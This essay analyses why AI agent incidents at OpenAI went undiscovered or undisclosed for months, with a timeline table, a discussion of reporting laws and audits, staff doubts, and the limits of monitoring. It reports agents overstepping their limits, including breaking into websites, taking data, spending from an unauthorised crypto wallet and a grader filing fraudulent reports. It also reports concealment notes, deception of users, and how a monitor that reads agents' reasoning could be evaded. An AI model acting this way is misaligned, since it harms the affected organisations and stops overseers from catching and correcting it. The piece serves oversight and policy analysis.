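In September, under pressure over the German wiki, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) points out that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep cases to itself. By 16 October it had listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four added that week all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it.

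| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt on US Department of Education site | 17 June | Not stated | Late September, from outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | By 12 August | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Payment from cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October, from OpenAI |
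| Hugging Face break-in | From 10 July | 19–20 July, after missed signs in late May | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| AI grader trying to file fraudulent reports | 6 October | Not stated | By 16 October, from OpenAI |

It is too early to say whether delays have shortened, even though the last row seems to show OpenAI getting faster. The list was compiled on 16 October, so it can include an October incident only if somebody found it within days. One that takes three months to find won't appear until January.

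### What caused the delays

Little in these records suggests that people missed the incidents because they all thought alike. The closest example is the German wiki incident, where OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before and so treated this case as familiar, much as NASA came to treat damaged O-rings and foam strikes as routine.

In a disclosed case from June, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model that graded its work marked some of the answers correct. This may be evidence that AI models share blind spots, but even a grader without the agent's blind spots would have passed stolen data if OpenAI had told it to check only the answers.

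Dependence on OpenAI played a larger part. Services Australia apparently learned from OpenAI what had happened on its own website, and OpenAI held the records of what the agent had done. This differs from the dependence that worries critics of concentrated AI markets, because an agency that had never bought an AI product would have been in the same position.

There is no sign that lost skill caused any of the delay. Services Australia's staff confirmed the weakness the day after they began testing for it, and outside investigators were quick too.

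Most of the identifiable delay came from slow or missing procedures. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity, so up to 54 days passed because the company lacked a check it has since introduced. Nobody passed the warning signs of late May to the people who needed them. In Australia, nobody read the email for a day and a half, testing didn't begin until after the weekend, and the news took several more days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI chose to wait 29 days before sending the email, and the weeks of silence about the German wiki were also a choice.

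However, emails and timelines are better at showing that a message went unread than that someone failed to suspect a problem. If an engineer skipped an agent's log in June because an AI-written summary looked fine, the published documents would probably not mention it. The incidents are therefore evidence against homogenisation or deskilling being the main cause, but they don't rule out that either contributed.

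### Deadlines and audits

Australia set up a task force to investigate the hack, review AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI promised to fund cyber defences and set up its own local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

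California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

If OpenAI had been required to report to Services Australia within 15 days of 12 August, the agency would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard 26 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the incident. The US state laws might not have applied anyway, since they deal with severe incidents and the agent injured nobody. They also require reports to American officials, who would then have had to warn Australia.

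A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it a reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare case because it chose to search through old runs, and a company that had not searched would have had nothing to report. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who asked which activities OpenAI's monitors covered might have discovered that it was running tests without them. But an annual audit would be much too slow to catch an individual incident like the one in June.

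### Doubts among the staff

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

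These doubts suggest that people close to the models still notice problems and disagree about them, and that some will talk to journalists even after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Companies sometimes act on such concerns. Smalley and Greig report that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to deceive users. In 2025, however, the company had launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' unease.

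Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that this would not make a model safe, and the summer's events support that claim. The agent that entered the Medicare portal and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in were both internal. Keeping a model internal also prevents customers from noticing odd behavior, which is how GPT-4o's was noticed.

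### The failures nobody caught

Many of the agents behind these incidents wrote down what they were doing. One agent in the Hugging Face break-in described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and the agent with the cryptocurrency wallet questioned whether it had permission. In another case, a model left notes telling its future self to "Be transparent only if asked", so even its attempt at concealment was in writing where OpenAI could find it.

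A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works best on agents like these. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that the company's monitoring can miss problems. It would be most likely to miss an agent that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning, and a system planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would have reason to do that.

Comparing independent searches can't establish how many incidents went unnoticed. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents, outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The company found half of the outsiders' cases, so if it also found half of all incidents, there were about 80. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. But the method assumes that either search could have found any of the incidents. If there were another 50 that neither could detect, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 80.

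Another problem with public catalogues is that companies supply most of the cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more cases only because it publishes more. In July, Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but it did not name them, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for similar cases.

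A company could measure part of what it misses by training a model to hide a known fault and timing how long investigators took to find it. It couldn't tell them what the fault was, or even whether there was one. The result would still reflect their ability to find the kinds of concealment people think of more than the kinds a model might develop by itself.
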